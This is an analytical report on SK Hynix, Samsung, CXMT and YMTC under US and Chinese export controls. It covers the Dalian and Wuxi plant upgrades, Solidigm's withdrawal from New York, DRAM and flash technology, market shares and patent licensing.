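The talks had begun well in late August, when Solidigm's co-chief executive, Richard Chin, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler of BIS. One person told Reuters that the officials seemed excited about an American flash plant and eager to find a solution. By early November, Solidigm executives had met with the Commerce Department nearly ten times, according to AsiaOne, and had drafted several versions of their license applications with its staff. Solidigm also hired its first head of government affairs,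 who came from the chip designer Qualcomm.

The department neither approved nor formally refused the licenses, and Kessler still opposed upgrades and expansion in China despite the prospect of plants in New York. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on US-China relations, told Reuters that nothing would happen "without a green light from the White House".

SK Hynix also needed the Treasury Department to waive its restrictions on outbound investment. These rules took effect in January 2025 and bar Americans and US companies from many kinds of investment in Chinese businesses that make advanced chips, including flash with 128 or more layers. A company organized in China counts as Chinese even if it has a foreign owner. SK Hynix is not a US company, but Solidigm is, so the rules probably applied because Solidigm took part in the purchase.

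The Treasury rules exempt a US company that is maintaining work its foreign subsidiary was doing before the rules took effect. Installing new machines in an empty building would be hard to describe as maintenance. The Treasury secretary can also exempt a deal in the national interest, but officials told the company they would wait to see what the Commerce Department did.

The deadline for a federal tax credit added pressure. The credit covers 35% of eligible investment in chip factories, so it could have been worth up to $15.75 billion on a $45 billion project, slightly more than Solidigm had hoped to raise from its share sale. To qualify, a company has to begin construction by the end of 2026, either by starting substantial physical work or by spending 5% of the project's cost, in this case $2.25 billion. In early November Anthony Picente, the executive of Oneida County, which includes Marcy,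 still hoped for an answer within a couple of weeks.

### Is filling an empty cleanroom an expansion?

According to ChinaTechNews.com's *World's most valuable memory chip maker to US* (2026), SK Hynix told Reuters in October that "no capacity expansion is being sought" for Mod B because it had completed the building in 2023. On this view, a plant's capacity is the cleanroom space already built, and installing tools only completes the original project. SK Hynix can also point out that it started the building before the US controls existed.

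The Commerce Department looks at what the plant can produce, and Mod B would let Dalian process 50,000 more wafers a month. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) says the disagreement is over what counts as expansion.

The department has the better case on the ordinary meaning of "expansion". An empty cleanroom produces no chips, and a 50% increase is ten times the 5% that the department allows recipients of its factory subsidies. Solidigm argued for the license on the grounds that Dalian would produce and sell more, which is hard to reconcile with SK Hynix's claim that it was not seeking expansion. Samsung's position in Xi'an is easier to defend because it can offset new V9 wafers by retiring V6 lines. SK Hynix could try something similar by moving part of its existing production into Mod B, but then it would not earn the extra revenue it wanted for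 New York.

SK Hynix also said in October that it was installing equipment in Mod B with US authorization. It lacks a license for the rest of the equipment, but it may have used its 2026 license, which allowed limited quantities, for the tools already in the building. The extra machines would need further approval whichever chip they made, and approval to add machines for 192-layer flash would not automatically include permission to make a newer generation.

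### Solidigm drops the New York site

Solidigm told New York officials on December 3 that it was withdrawing, and it ended its option to lease the land in Marcy, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). *Solidigm won't build chip plant Near Utica* (Gorbman, 2026) reported that local officials had hoped for several thousand jobs. A spokesperson for Governor Kathy Hochul blamed the Trump administration for failing to clear a path for the investment. Picente said that Solidigm could not get everything it needed to commit "to this site, or to any site, at this time", and that it still lacked the licenses.

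A person familiar with the decision told Reuters that the slowdown in the flash market was also a factor. Prices fell in November for every kind of flash product, and lower prices reduce both the money Dalian could contribute and the likely profit from new American plants. The license delay probably mattered more to the timing, because Solidigm had only four weeks left to begin construction and qualify for the tax credit.

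Solidigm says it is still considering locations worldwide for a flash plant and has made no decision. The Commerce Department could still license the tools for Mod B, but SK Hynix no longer has a specific American project to offer in return. Production at Mod B in the first half of 2027 now looks unlikely, except on a small scale with the tools already installed.

The move to 240 layers in the existing building did not formally depend on the New York project. The research on chips with more than 300 layers is more doubtful, because it was reportedly meant to prepare for production in the US.

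## Can SK Hynix make advanced RAM in Wuxi, and how close is CXMT?

SK Hynix already makes fairly advanced RAM in Wuxi. By January 2026 about 90% of the plant's production was 1a, a generation of DRAM that the company introduced in 2021. It keeps production of two newer generations, and of its HBM, in South Korea. CXMT now sells roughly as much DRAM as Wuxi makes, including many of the same kinds, but each chip probably costs CXMT more to produce.

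### How DRAM advances

A DRAM cell consists of a transistor and a tiny capacitor, which holds electric charge. To read a cell, the chip switches on the transistor, which lets the charge flow onto a long wire. An amplifier at the end of the wire detects the small change in voltage. Reading drains the capacitor, so the chip must then write the bit back.

Manufacturers stack hundreds of layers of cells in flash, but they don't yet mass-produce DRAM this way, so they fit more data on a DRAM chip mainly by shrinking the cells. This is hard because each cell's capacitor must still hold enough charge for the amplifier to detect. How much it can hold depends on the area of its plates and the insulator between them. As cells get narrower, manufacturers make the capacitors taller and use "high-k" insulators, which let the same area hold more charge.

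The industry calls the generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Begins Mass Production of 4th Generation 10nm-Class DRAM* explains the first four names. All six generations have features between 10 and 20 nanometers. The sizes in the table are approximate because manufacturers measure them differently.

| Generation | Approximate half-pitch | SK Hynix's use of EUV | Where SK Hynix makes it |
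|---|---|---|---|
| 1y | 17 nm | None | Wuxi's main process in early 2023 |
| 1z | 16 nm | None | Wuxi's main process before the latest conversion |
| 1a | 14 nm | Limited | Korea and Wuxi |
| 1b | 12–13 nm | More | Korea |
| 1c | 11–12 nm | More | Korea |

EUV matters much more for DRAM than for flash. The previous type of lithography uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, which can't print the finest DRAM patterns in one exposure. Instead, a manufacturer can print widely spaced lines, coat their sides with a thin film and then remove the original lines. The remaining film forms twice as many lines, and repeating the process doubles them again. Each round adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps, which create more chances for error. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and can often print these patterns in a single exposure.

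SK Hynix first mass-produced DRAM with EUV in July 2021, when it introduced 1a. ETNews reported that a 1a wafer yielded about 25% more DRAM than a 1z wafer. The company has since used EUV more widely, and in September 2025 it installed a more precise version in Icheon, South Korea, according to TrendForce's *SK Hynix Leads the Pack to Introduce ASML’s High-NA EUV System* (2025).

EUV isn't necessary for 1a, though. Micron made its equivalents of 1a and 1b without it and adopted it only for the next generation. A manufacturer in China could in principle do the same, if it had enough of the other tools and could keep the extra steps that requires from ruining too many chips.

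### How Wuxi got to 1a

SK Hynix originally wanted to install EUV machines in Wuxi itself. In November 2021 Reuters reported that the plan was at risk because US officials didn't want the machines in China. According to the Taipei Times version of the report, the plant then made about half of SK Hynix's DRAM and 15% of the world's. A source familiar with the company's operations in China said the company would need EUV within two to three years to control costs. SK Hynix's chief executive, Lee Seok-hee, had raised the issue in Washington that July.

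The South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war clouds SK Hynix’s plans to upgrade memory chip plant* reported that a White House official declined to discuss the case, but said the administration wanted to stop China from using American and allied technology to develop state-of-the-art chipmaking. Korean ownership of the plant didn't remove that concern. Dan Hutcheson, chief executive of the research firm VLSIresearch, told Reuters that China could always seize a machine once it was in the country.

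The October 2022 controls put the plant's future in doubt. A senior SK Hynix executive reportedly told analysts that the company might sell it in an extreme case (Che, *SK Hynix executive says Korean chip maker may sell China fab*). In spring 2023, TrendForce reported that SK Hynix had given up on moving Wuxi's main process from 1y to 1z. The company would instead run more of the old 21-nanometer lines, for basic consumer products and the Chinese market, and add new capacity in Korea (Che, *SK Hynix halts plans to upgrade chip tech at Wuxi plant*).

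The retreat was brief, if it happened at all. In October 2023 VEU status gave Wuxi access to almost every American tool except EUV, and in January 2024 SK Hynix announced that it would convert the plant to 1a. The conversion took two years, according to a translated ETNews article on the chip industry forum SemiWiki (2026). The article gives 1z as the starting point, so Wuxi must have already made the move to 1z that TrendForce said SK Hynix had abandoned.

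SK Hynix invested 581 billion won (about $410 million) in Wuxi in 2025, up from 287.3 billion the year before, according to business report figures that TrendForce relayed. Most of the company's equipment transactions in China that year were for Wuxi, but it also invested 440.6 billion won in Dalian, 52% more than in 2024.

Even after doubling, SK Hynix's investment in Wuxi was small. The company spent 27.5 trillion won on property, plants and equipment worldwide in 2025, according to its prospectus for US investors, *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026). The 581 billion won invested in Wuxi is about 2% of that, though the plant makes more than a third of the company's DRAM. The two figures may not measure spending in the same way, and the conversion probably used some secondhand machines. TrendForce mentions a Korean report that SK Hynix was sending equipment from its Korean plants to China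 and taking older machines back.

### Do the wafers travel to Korea?

According to the ETNews article on SemiWiki, SK Hynix carries out the EUV step for Wuxi's chips in Korea and does the rest of the work in China. The article cites industry sources for the conversion and doesn't quote the company on the EUV arrangement. SemiMedia's *SK hynix completes Wuxi DRAM fab upgrade, enabling advanced 1a process production* (2026), published a week later, gives the same figures for the plant, so it is probably a retelling and adds little confirmation.

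The arrangement is physically possible. Wuxi processes 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month, so a 90% share for 1a would be 162,000 to 171,000 wafers. A bare 300-millimeter wafer weighs about 130 grams, so a month's worth would weigh a little over 20 tonnes without packaging. A large cargo plane can carry 100 tonnes. Two or three EUV machines could expose each of those wafers once.

The harder part is keeping half-finished wafers perfectly clean in transit and fitting the trip into a process that already takes months. ETNews reports that this adds complexity and freight costs. SK Hynix could have avoided both by developing a version of 1a without EUV, as Micron did, but that would have meant redesigning part of the process and probably buying more tools for Wuxi. Using the EUV machines it already had in Korea was simpler, and ETNews's report is probably right.

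Making 1b in Wuxi this way would be much harder. SK Hynix is generally understood to use EUV for only one layer of 1a, but for several layers in later generations. Because those layers come at different stages of production, with other steps in between, the wafers would have to make several round trips to Korea, or a long stretch of the process would have to move there. Either way, production would take longer and cost more.

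### What does Wuxi make now?

The Wuxi plant has two DRAM buildings: C2, opened in 2006, and C2F, opened in 2019. SK Hynix also owns 45% of a company that packages chips nearby. The plant accounted for 35–40% of SK Hynix's DRAM output in 2025 according to TrendForce, and for 30–40% according to the January 2026 ETNews article. Both ranges are lower than the 50% Reuters reported in 2021. Most of SK Hynix's new DRAM capacity since then has been in Korea, which would reduce Wuxi's share even if the plant processed as many wafers as before.

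Its main products are general-purpose DRAM, including DDR5 for PCs and servers. Some of this could well go into AI servers, which have ordinary processors as well as AI processors. The ordinary processors use DDR5 as their main memory, and according to the prospectus, they are taking on a larger role in AI systems, which increases the DRAM that each server needs. Intel approved SK Hynix's 1a-based DDR5 for its server processors in January 2023, so this generation is good enough for servers. But SK Hynix reports its DRAM sales for the whole company, and there is no public count of how many Wuxi chips end up in AI data centers.

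Wuxi's 1a chips almost certainly don't go into SK Hynix's current HBM. The company builds HBM4 and its predecessor, HBM3E, from 1b chips, which it makes in Korea. The next versions, HBM4E and HBM5, are based on 1c, according to TechInsights' *SK hynix D1c DRAM Node Analysis*. 1c chips are already on sale in ordinary memory, and TechInsights' *Quick Look at SK hynix D1c DRAM Node* (2026) examined one from a DDR5 module.

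Wuxi can still help SK Hynix make more HBM indirectly. Every wafer of ordinary DRAM made in Wuxi is one that the Korean plants don't have to make, so they have more room for HBM, which earns far more per bit. The technology newsletter Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You* estimates that HBM made up about 8% of the DRAM bits SK Hynix shipped in 2025 but about 40% of its DRAM revenue. It also puts HBM's price at five times that of standard DRAM. These numbers don't quite fit together, since at five times the price, 8% of the bits would bring in only 30% of the revenue, but both imply that HBM sells for several times as much per bit as the ordinary DRAM made in Wuxi.

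### How big is CXMT?

CXMT had 10% of the global DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, about a third of SK Hynix's 29.1% share in the first quarter, according to figures in the prospectus from the research firm IDC.

Wuxi alone would have a share of about 10–12% if all of SK Hynix's DRAM sold for the same price per bit. If HBM brings in 40% of the company's DRAM revenue and Wuxi makes none of it, the plant's share falls to 7–8%. The true figure was probably in between, because ordinary DRAM became much more expensive in early 2026. CXMT is therefore about as big a supplier as the Wuxi plant, or slightly bigger.

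Most estimates from late 2025 put CXMT's capacity between 250,000 and 300,000 wafers a month, well above Wuxi's 180,000 to 190,000. But CXMT gets fewer good chips from each wafer, so its lead in chip output is smaller than its lead in wafers.

The memory shortage has transformed CXMT's finances. In 2024 it lost money on sales of about 24 billion yuan ($3.4 billion). SK Hynix's DRAM revenue of 40.7 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026 and its 29.1% market share imply a world market of about $92 billion for the quarter. CXMT's share of about a tenth would be worth $9 billion, so it was probably selling more than twice as much in a quarter as in all of 2024. This estimate is rough because the two companies' market shares come from different quarters and may come from different research firms.

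CXMT applied at the end of 2025 to list its shares in Shanghai and raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion). The listing drew a lot of attention in the summer of 2026, but the sum equals only about six weeks of CXMT's sales at the rate estimated above. If much of that revenue is profit, high DRAM prices now matter more than the stock market for funding new plants.

### How good are CXMT's chips without EUV?

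CXMT can't buy EUV machines, so it has to print its finest patterns in several rounds. TechInsights took apart one of CXMT's DDR5 chips in early 2025 and found features of about 16 nanometers, similar to 1z. CXMT may have improved the process since then. Phil S. Lee, an executive director at Mirae Asset Global Investments in Hong Kong, said in August 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were still at least two generations behind, according to China Money Network's *China’s Semiconductor Industry Threatens Korean Market, Says Financial Expert* (2026). A new generation arrives about every two years, so this fits the three-to-four-year estimate analysts gave The Korea Times.

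Comparing product names makes the gap look smaller, because CXMT can meet the same standard as SK Hynix with an older process. Li (2026) reported in *CXMT-SK Hynix LPDDR6 race shifts to yields, customers and capacity* that CXMT was preparing limited production of LPDDR6, the newest standard for smartphone memory, around the end of 2026. A standard such as DDR5 or LPDDR6 specifies how a chip communicates with the rest of the device, but manufacturers decide how small to make the cells. A chip made with an older process is larger, so fewer fit on a wafer.

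CXMT's DRAM could cost considerably more to make than Wuxi's. If CXMT's process is equivalent to 1z, it needs 25% more wafers than Wuxi to make the same amount of DRAM at the same yield. If its yield is also lower, at an assumed 80% to Wuxi's 90%, it needs 41% more. Its 250,000 to 300,000 wafers would then produce as much DRAM as 178,000 to 213,000 of Wuxi's, which would still roughly match the plant's output. The extra patterning rounds also add to the cost of each wafer.

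CXMT hopes to catch up by using a different cell design. Its president, Cao Kanyu, said on October 10 that the company planned to introduce a DDR5 server module with "4F-squared" cells by the end of 2026, according to *China's CXMT pushes into next-gen DRAM, but can it compete on cost?* (Jie, 2026). F is the half-pitch, and conventional cells have an area of 6F². CXMT's design stands the transistor upright, which reduces the area to 4F².

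At 16 nanometers, a conventional cell takes up 6 × 16², or 1,536 square nanometers, and a 4F² cell takes up 1,024. To make a conventional cell that small, a manufacturer would need an F of about 13 nanometers, which is between the 1a and 1b generations. So in theory, CXMT could make smaller cells than Wuxi's without using EUV.

The saving on a whole chip is smaller, because other circuits take up much of a DRAM chip. Cells that are a third smaller would allow 50% more chips per wafer if a chip contained nothing else. Samsung presented a working 4F² prototype in February 2026 and estimated a gain of just over 20%. The prototype required bonding two wafers together, which adds cost. Jie reports that the extra steps and low yields could cancel out the benefit of smaller cells. SK Hynix is also researching the design, and neither company has given a production date.

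CXMT could release a module this year without being able to make it cheaply or in large numbers, so the price and volume in 2027 will be more informative than the launch. Investors were still nervous about CXMT, and on October 13 Samsung's shares fell 7.4% and SK Hynix's fell 10.1%, although worries about AI spending were also pushing the market down. Reuters published its report on Xi'an and Dalian eight days later, when CXMT was still in the news, which may be one reason Tom's Hardware named the wrong rival.

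HBM is harder for CXMT. *China memory catch-up broadens* (Li, 2026) reports that the company has extended its HBM plans and is mass-producing DRAM with high-k materials. But stacking chips magnifies any weakness in manufacturing. If 99% of chips survive stacking, 89% of 12-chip stacks will work. If 95% survive, only 54% will, and one failure can waste 11 good chips. Customers also test each supplier's HBM for a long time before buying it. CXMT may well sell HBM to Chinese makers of AI processors, which have trouble getting it from abroad, long before it can compete for Nvidia's orders.

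### Where do CXMT and SK Hynix compete?

The strongest competition is in ordinary DRAM for phones, PCs and servers, especially in China. Wuxi makes this kind of DRAM, and CXMT appears to be about one generation behind the plant. The prospectus lists CXMT, Samsung and Micron as major competitors in DRAM. It doesn't list YMTC, which is now also moving into DRAM, as a major competitor in flash.

CXMT's growth hasn't yet obviously hurt SK Hynix in China. SK Hynix's Chinese sales subsidiaries took in 12.8 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026, nearly five times as much as a year earlier, though that figure includes flash and owes a lot to higher prices. During a shortage, customers buy whatever they can get, and even a manufacturer with high costs can make good money.

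CXMT's higher costs will matter when prices fall, but it may accept thin profits to keep its plants busy and gain customers. Wuxi would probably come under pressure before SK Hynix's Korean plants, because its chips are the easiest to replace with CXMT's. Wuxi also has less room to improve than CXMT, which can keep refining its process and may get the 4F² design to work. Wuxi will have trouble moving past 1a as long as it can't have EUV machines.

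The chips that SK Hynix keeps in Korea are much safer from CXMT for now. CXMT has no equivalent of 1c in production and sells hardly any HBM, where SK Hynix earns more than half of the market's revenue. SK Hynix is also directing its money to Korea. The major construction projects listed in the prospectus are in Yongin, Cheongju and Indiana, with none in China.

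## How did YMTC overtake Samsung in China's flash market?

The Chinese company YMTC already outsells Samsung in China's NAND flash market. According to Omdia figures that 권 reported, YMTC's share rose from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix's from 20% to 17%. YMTC probably gained mainly because it had more flash to sell during a shortage, in a market where many buyers already favored a Chinese supplier.

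The combined share of the remaining suppliers, chiefly Micron, Japan's Kioxia and the American company SanDisk, fell from 16% to 11%. They lost almost as many percentage points as Samsung and SK Hynix combined, from a much smaller base.

Samsung may still be selling more in China than before. A drop in market share from 36% to 33.5% leaves its sales unchanged if the market grows by 7.5%, and flash prices alone rose far more than that in early 2026.

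### YMTC's share in the rest of the world

YMTC is much smaller outside China. The bank UBS put its share of the global NAND market at 11.8% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's premiere memory-maker YMTC plans two additional Wuhan fabs*. Counterpoint put its global share by shipments at about 14% in mid-2026, as reported in 虎嗅网's *长江存储IPO，会是“王者归来”序章吗* (2026). 권 reports Omdia's wafer forecasts for 2026 and 2027.

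| Measure | YMTC | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese market, 2025 (Omdia) | 28% | 36% | 20% |
| Chinese market, second quarter of 2026 (Omdia) | 38.5% | 33.5% | 17% |
| Global market, 2025 (UBS) | 11.8% | 30.4% | 16% |
| Global shipments, mid-2026 (Counterpoint) | 14% | 25% | 22% |
| Wafers, 2026 forecast (Omdia) | 2.01 million | 4.77 million | 2.79 million |
| Wafers, 2027 forecast (Omdia) | 2.496 million | 4.845 million | 2.865 million |

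Counterpoint ranks YMTC third globally by shipments but fifth by revenue, behind Micron and Kioxia. TrendForce ranked it third by both measures in the first quarter of 2026, according to data from YMTC's stock market prospectus cited in 财经网's *全球第三，中国第一！科创板又一巨型IPO获受理* (2026). The companies below Samsung and SK Hynix have similar market shares, so a small difference in method can change their order.

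Most of YMTC's sales are in China. 华尔街见闻's *中国存储穿越被围堵的10年* uses an estimate that Chinese companies buy a little over 30% of the world's NAND. At 30%, YMTC's 38.5% share of the Chinese market would equal about 11.6% of the world market. Its global share is about 14%, so more than 80% of its sales would be in China, and it would have only 3–4% of the market elsewhere. These figures come from several firms, but the difference between YMTC's shares inside and outside China is too large to be an artifact of combining them.

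Omdia expects YMTC to process 24% more wafers in 2027, compared with 1.6% more for Samsung and 2.7% more for SK Hynix. YMTC would add 486,000 wafers, while Samsung and SK Hynix would add 75,000 each.

### How Xtacking works

Flash makers used to put a chip's control circuits beside the memory cells, and many later moved them underneath. YMTC makes the circuits and cells on separate wafers and bonds them together, a method it calls Xtacking. It announced Xtacking in 2018 and began mass-producing a 64-layer chip with it in 2019. Its earlier 32-layer chip didn't use bonding, according to TechInsights' *Brief View the YMTC Xtacking4.0 Technology*.

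To join the wafers, the manufacturer polishes both until they are extremely flat. Each has an insulating surface with tiny copper pads. A machine turns one wafer over and lines it up with the other so that the pads meet. The insulating surfaces stick together, and heat makes the copper expand and fuse, which connects the cells to their circuits. Engineers call this hybrid bonding because the joint contains both insulator and metal. The manufacturer then thins the back of one wafer, adds outside connections and cuts the bonded pair into chips.

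The method saves space because the control circuits no longer sit beside the cells. 凤凰网's *日媒：为量产400层闪存，三星海力士排队向长江存储要授权* (2026) reports that cells take up more than 90% of the area of a bonded chip, compared with 65–75% of a conventional one. If the share rises from 70% to 90%, a chip with the same cells can be 22% smaller (1 − 70 ÷ 90). YMTC advertises a saving of about 25%. The saving is smaller when compared with chips like Samsung's V8, which already have their circuits under the cells.

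Making the circuits on a separate wafer also protects them from heat. Circuits built underneath the memory cells have to withstand the hot steps that form the cells, which limits how fast the transistors can be. With Xtacking, YMTC can make the circuits with a process similar to the one used for processor chips. It can also work on both wafers at once. YMTC says in *About Xtacking®* that this shortens product development by at least three months and manufacturing time by 20%.

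A memory maker could buy the circuit wafers from another company. 凤凰网 reports that Claire Wen, an analyst at Omdia, told Nikkei Asia this would let the memory maker use more advanced logic manufacturing without building all the capacity itself.

The main costs are a second wafer for every wafer of memory and the step of bonding the two together. Misaligned pads can ruin chips, and a defect in either half wastes the other. For example, if 95% of the memory halves and 97% of the circuit halves work, only about 92% of the finished chips will. 虎嗅网 points out that in 2018 it wasn't obvious these costs were worthwhile. Kioxia began mass-producing flash with a similar design around 2023.

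### What YMTC makes now

YMTC has changed its Xtacking design as it added layers. The second version built the cells in two decks to reach 128 layers. The third, in 2022, brought signals and power out through the back of the wafer and reached 232 layers, when Samsung had only samples of its 236-layer chip. The fourth uses less area for word-line connections and other parts that don't store data.

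Reuters reported in October that YMTC now mainly produces 160-layer and 232-layer flash, makes a 294-layer chip in small volume, and plans to go beyond 300. Other accounts say its most advanced product has 267 layers. This is probably the same chip as the 294-layer one. Some layers in a flash chip only switch strings of cells on and off or act as spacers, and not everyone counts them. TechInsights' *YMTC's New Xtacking4.0* found 160 active layers but 180 in total in one YMTC chip, a difference of 12.5%, which is close to the 10% difference between 267 and 294. The 294 figure alone therefore doesn't show that YMTC is ahead of Samsung's 286-layer V9.

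The 160-layer chip is newer than the 232-layer one. YMTC may have chosen fewer layers because shallower holes are easier to etch with the tools it can still get.

### Growth under US restrictions

In early 2022 YMTC passed Apple's tests and was about to become the third supplier of flash for iPhones. The US imposed its export controls that October, and in December it put YMTC on the Entity List, so suppliers now need a license to sell the company anything under US export jurisdiction. YMTC lost the Apple order and access to tools, parts and materials it had planned to use.

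The company lost 19.2 billion yuan in 2023, slightly more than its revenue that year. Much of the loss came from falling flash prices, which led it to write down its inventory by about 11.4 billion yuan.

State investors kept YMTC going after its original main shareholder, the technology group Tsinghua Unigroup, went into bankruptcy restructuring in 2021. A state-owned investment company in Wuhan took over Unigroup's stake in 2022 for 5.1 billion yuan, according to *日赚3.7亿、募资330亿碾压长鑫！长江存储IPO招股书里的“冰与火”* (雅萱, 2026). Two local investment companies and two national chip funds now own about 75% of YMTC between them, though none owns enough to control it alone. Total investment in the company's first three plants exceeds 270 billion yuan (nearly $40 billion).

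YMTC also turned to Chinese toolmakers. Tom's Hardware reports that about 45% of its equipment is now Chinese, compared with 15–30% at Chinese chip plants generally. This also helps toolmakers such as AMEC, which need a working production line to test and improve their machines. But YMTC built its first two plants largely with Western equipment before the Entity List decision, so its current output is weak evidence that Chinese tools are sufficient on their own.

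The third plant will be a better test because more than half of its tools are Chinese, including some for stacking the layers. Reuters reported in April 2026 that the plant, also in Wuhan, would begin operating late in the year and reach 50,000 wafers a month in 2027. YMTC's existing plants can process 200,000 a month. The company also plans two more plants of 100,000 wafers a month each. Reuters found no schedule or location for them, but Tom's Hardware places them in Wuhan.

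YMTC plans to use about half of the third plant and part of the other two to make DRAM, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC to more than double capacity with new fabs* and Tom's Hardware. YMTC has sent samples of low-power DRAM to customers and is working on the vertical connections that HBM requires.

If the third plant reaches 50,000 wafers a month and half of them are NAND, it can add at most 300,000 NAND wafers a year, well short of the 486,000 in Omdia's forecast. The older plants would have to supply the rest. They seem to have spare capacity, since the forecast for 2026 works out to only 167,500 wafers a month.

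In August 2026 YMTC applied to raise 33 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange. It plans to spend 20.8 billion yuan upgrading existing lines and the rest on research, all at its current site. Like Samsung in Xi'an, it can produce more storage by converting these lines. It has little need to raise money for this, as it made a profit of 33.4 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026.

### Why did YMTC's share rise?

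Chinese buyers' preferences are the best explanation for the gap between YMTC's market share at home and abroad. Its prices and factories can't explain the gap, because foreign customers could benefit from them too. YMTC's five largest customers account for 52–65% of its revenue, and 华尔街见闻's *长存控股闯关IPO* describes its core business as heavily dependent on big domestic buyers. Governments have also influenced buyers' choices. In 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products, and from December 2027 a US law will stop federal agencies from buying products that contain YMTC chips.

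But Chinese buyers had the same reasons in 2025, when YMTC's share was 28%. Something else must have changed, or their preference became much stronger.

YMTC's share of global shipments rose from 11% to 14% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so its shipments grew faster than the rest of the industry's. If its share in China had grown in the same proportion, it would have gone from 28% to about 36%, enough to pass Samsung. Because the 11% and 14% figures are rounded, the result could be anywhere from 33% to 39%. By this estimate, higher output explains between half and all of the increase in YMTC's share in China.

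Figures in the prospectus suggest that YMTC's revenue grew in the first quarter mainly because prices rose. Revenue was 47 billion yuan, about three times the quarterly average for 2025, but the average price of its flash was 2.7 times as high. YMTC therefore sold only about 9% more storage than the 2025 average, assuming that the price is per unit of storage and that flash made up a similar share of revenue in both periods. Either YMTC's shipments grew a lot in the second quarter, or foreign suppliers were also sending less flash to China, which they had reason to do when American cloud companies were paying high prices.

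Limits on the Korean plants are a weaker explanation. Micron, Kioxia and SanDisk don't process flash wafers in China, yet their combined share fell by almost a third, while Samsung's fell by 7% and SK Hynix's by 15%. Samsung could also import nearly any American tool to Xi'an until the end of 2025, and both Korean companies can supply Chinese customers from Korea. The restrictions may have discouraged earlier investment, and could do more harm in 2027 if the annual licenses delay conversions.

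YMTC doesn't seem to have gained share by selling cheaply. Its gross margin on flash was 79% in the first quarter, about the same as SK Hynix's margin across all its products. Its unit cost fell 9% from the 2025 average while the price nearly tripled. YMTC may still have charged a little less than Samsung for comparable drives. It earns less per unit of storage than Samsung, but at least partly because it sells more consumer products. Analysts cited by DIGITIMES also attribute Chinese memory makers' recent gains more to capacity than to price.

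Quarterly figures for how much storage each company sold in China would make these causes much easier to tell apart. For example, if Samsung's volume there fell while its worldwide volume rose, it was probably sending flash to better-paying customers elsewhere.

### The Korean companies' need for YMTC's patents

Samsung and SK Hynix now want to use wafer bonding too, because as chips approach 400 layers, the stack puts more mechanical stress on the circuits underneath and exposes them to more heat. Samsung's V10 has its circuits on a separate wafer, and in August 2026 SK Hynix showed a 375-layer chip as its next generation.

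YMTC adopted hybrid bonding first and patented much of what it learned. The patent research firm KnowMade counted 119 published YMTC patents related to the technique by January 2024, compared with 83 for Samsung and 11 for SK Hynix. The count doesn't measure how important each patent is, but Korean reports described YMTC's as hard to avoid.

TrendForce's *Samsung Rumored to Adopt Hybrid Bonding Patent from China’s YMTC* (February 2025) relayed a report that Samsung would use YMTC's patents from V10 onward and that SK Hynix was in talks. On November 25, 2026, Nikkei Asia cited three people who said Samsung and SK Hynix had agreed to use parts of Xtacking under cross-licenses, in which each side lets the other use its patents. YMTC didn't respond, SK Hynix declined to comment, and Samsung said only that bonding had advantages over conventional methods.

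The evidence is better for Samsung than for SK Hynix. YMTC says in its prospectus that it reached a cross-licensing agreement with a leading international company in 2025. This fits the Samsung reports, although 财经网's account of the prospectus doesn't name the company. The only evidence for SK Hynix is the unnamed sources and the earlier rumor.

A cross-license also helps YMTC, which entered the market long after its competitors had patented the basics of 3D flash. YMTC has been suing Micron for patent infringement since 2023, possibly to get a similar deal.

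### China's draft export rule

China may soon require a license for such agreements. *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, December 7, 2026) reports that a draft rule would cover exports of the bonding technology used in 3D NAND. The draft also covers DRAM but doesn't list finished chips or SSDs.

In a draft dated October 16, China's Commerce Ministry and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalog of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, Announcement No. 48, 2026). Of these, 23 come under artificial intelligence, and *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that they include design technology for 3D flash. The flash technology is among the 26 that would be restricted rather than the 14 that would be prohibited, so companies could still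 apply for a license to export it.

Public comments closed on November 15, and the rule was still a draft in early December, but one part already applies. Since October 16, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, including by licensing intellectual property for use abroad. They must also register exports that had begun but were not complete. A new patent license from YMTC to a Korean company would probably need registration now and an export license once the catalog takes effect. It is less clear whether an existing agreement counts as a completed export.

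The ministry has promised automatic licenses for some exports. For AI technologies, these include joint research using foreign resources and having chips manufactured abroad, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. They mention easier treatment for licensing some biomedical technology to foreign companies, but nothing similar for flash. The draft also exempts technology already in the public domain. Patents are public documents, but using the inventions requires permission, so YMTC couldn't safely assume that the exemption covers patented technology.

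A ministry spokesperson said the revision didn't target any country, but it would give Beijing a say in Samsung's and SK Hynix's next generations of flash, including chips they make in Korea. If China refused a license, Samsung would still have its own bonding process and equipment, but YMTC could sue for infringement in any country where it holds the relevant patents.

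## Do the upgrades help or undermine US aims?

Converting old flash lines in Xi'an and Dalian to make newer chips probably does the United States slightly more good than harm. It adds storage for American data centers, and YMTC has less to learn from the plants than it did in 2022. The case for filling SK Hynix's empty building in Dalian is weaker now that Solidigm has dropped the New York project. The US aims conflict, so both judgments depend on how much weight each one gets.

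### What the United States wants

The export controls are meant to slow China's advanced chipmaking. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the US should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. McGuire (2025), a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that Sullivan considered the older goal of staying a couple of generations ahead insufficient. The controls restrict who can make the chips rather than who can buy them, since Samsung may still sell ordinary flash to most Chinese customers.

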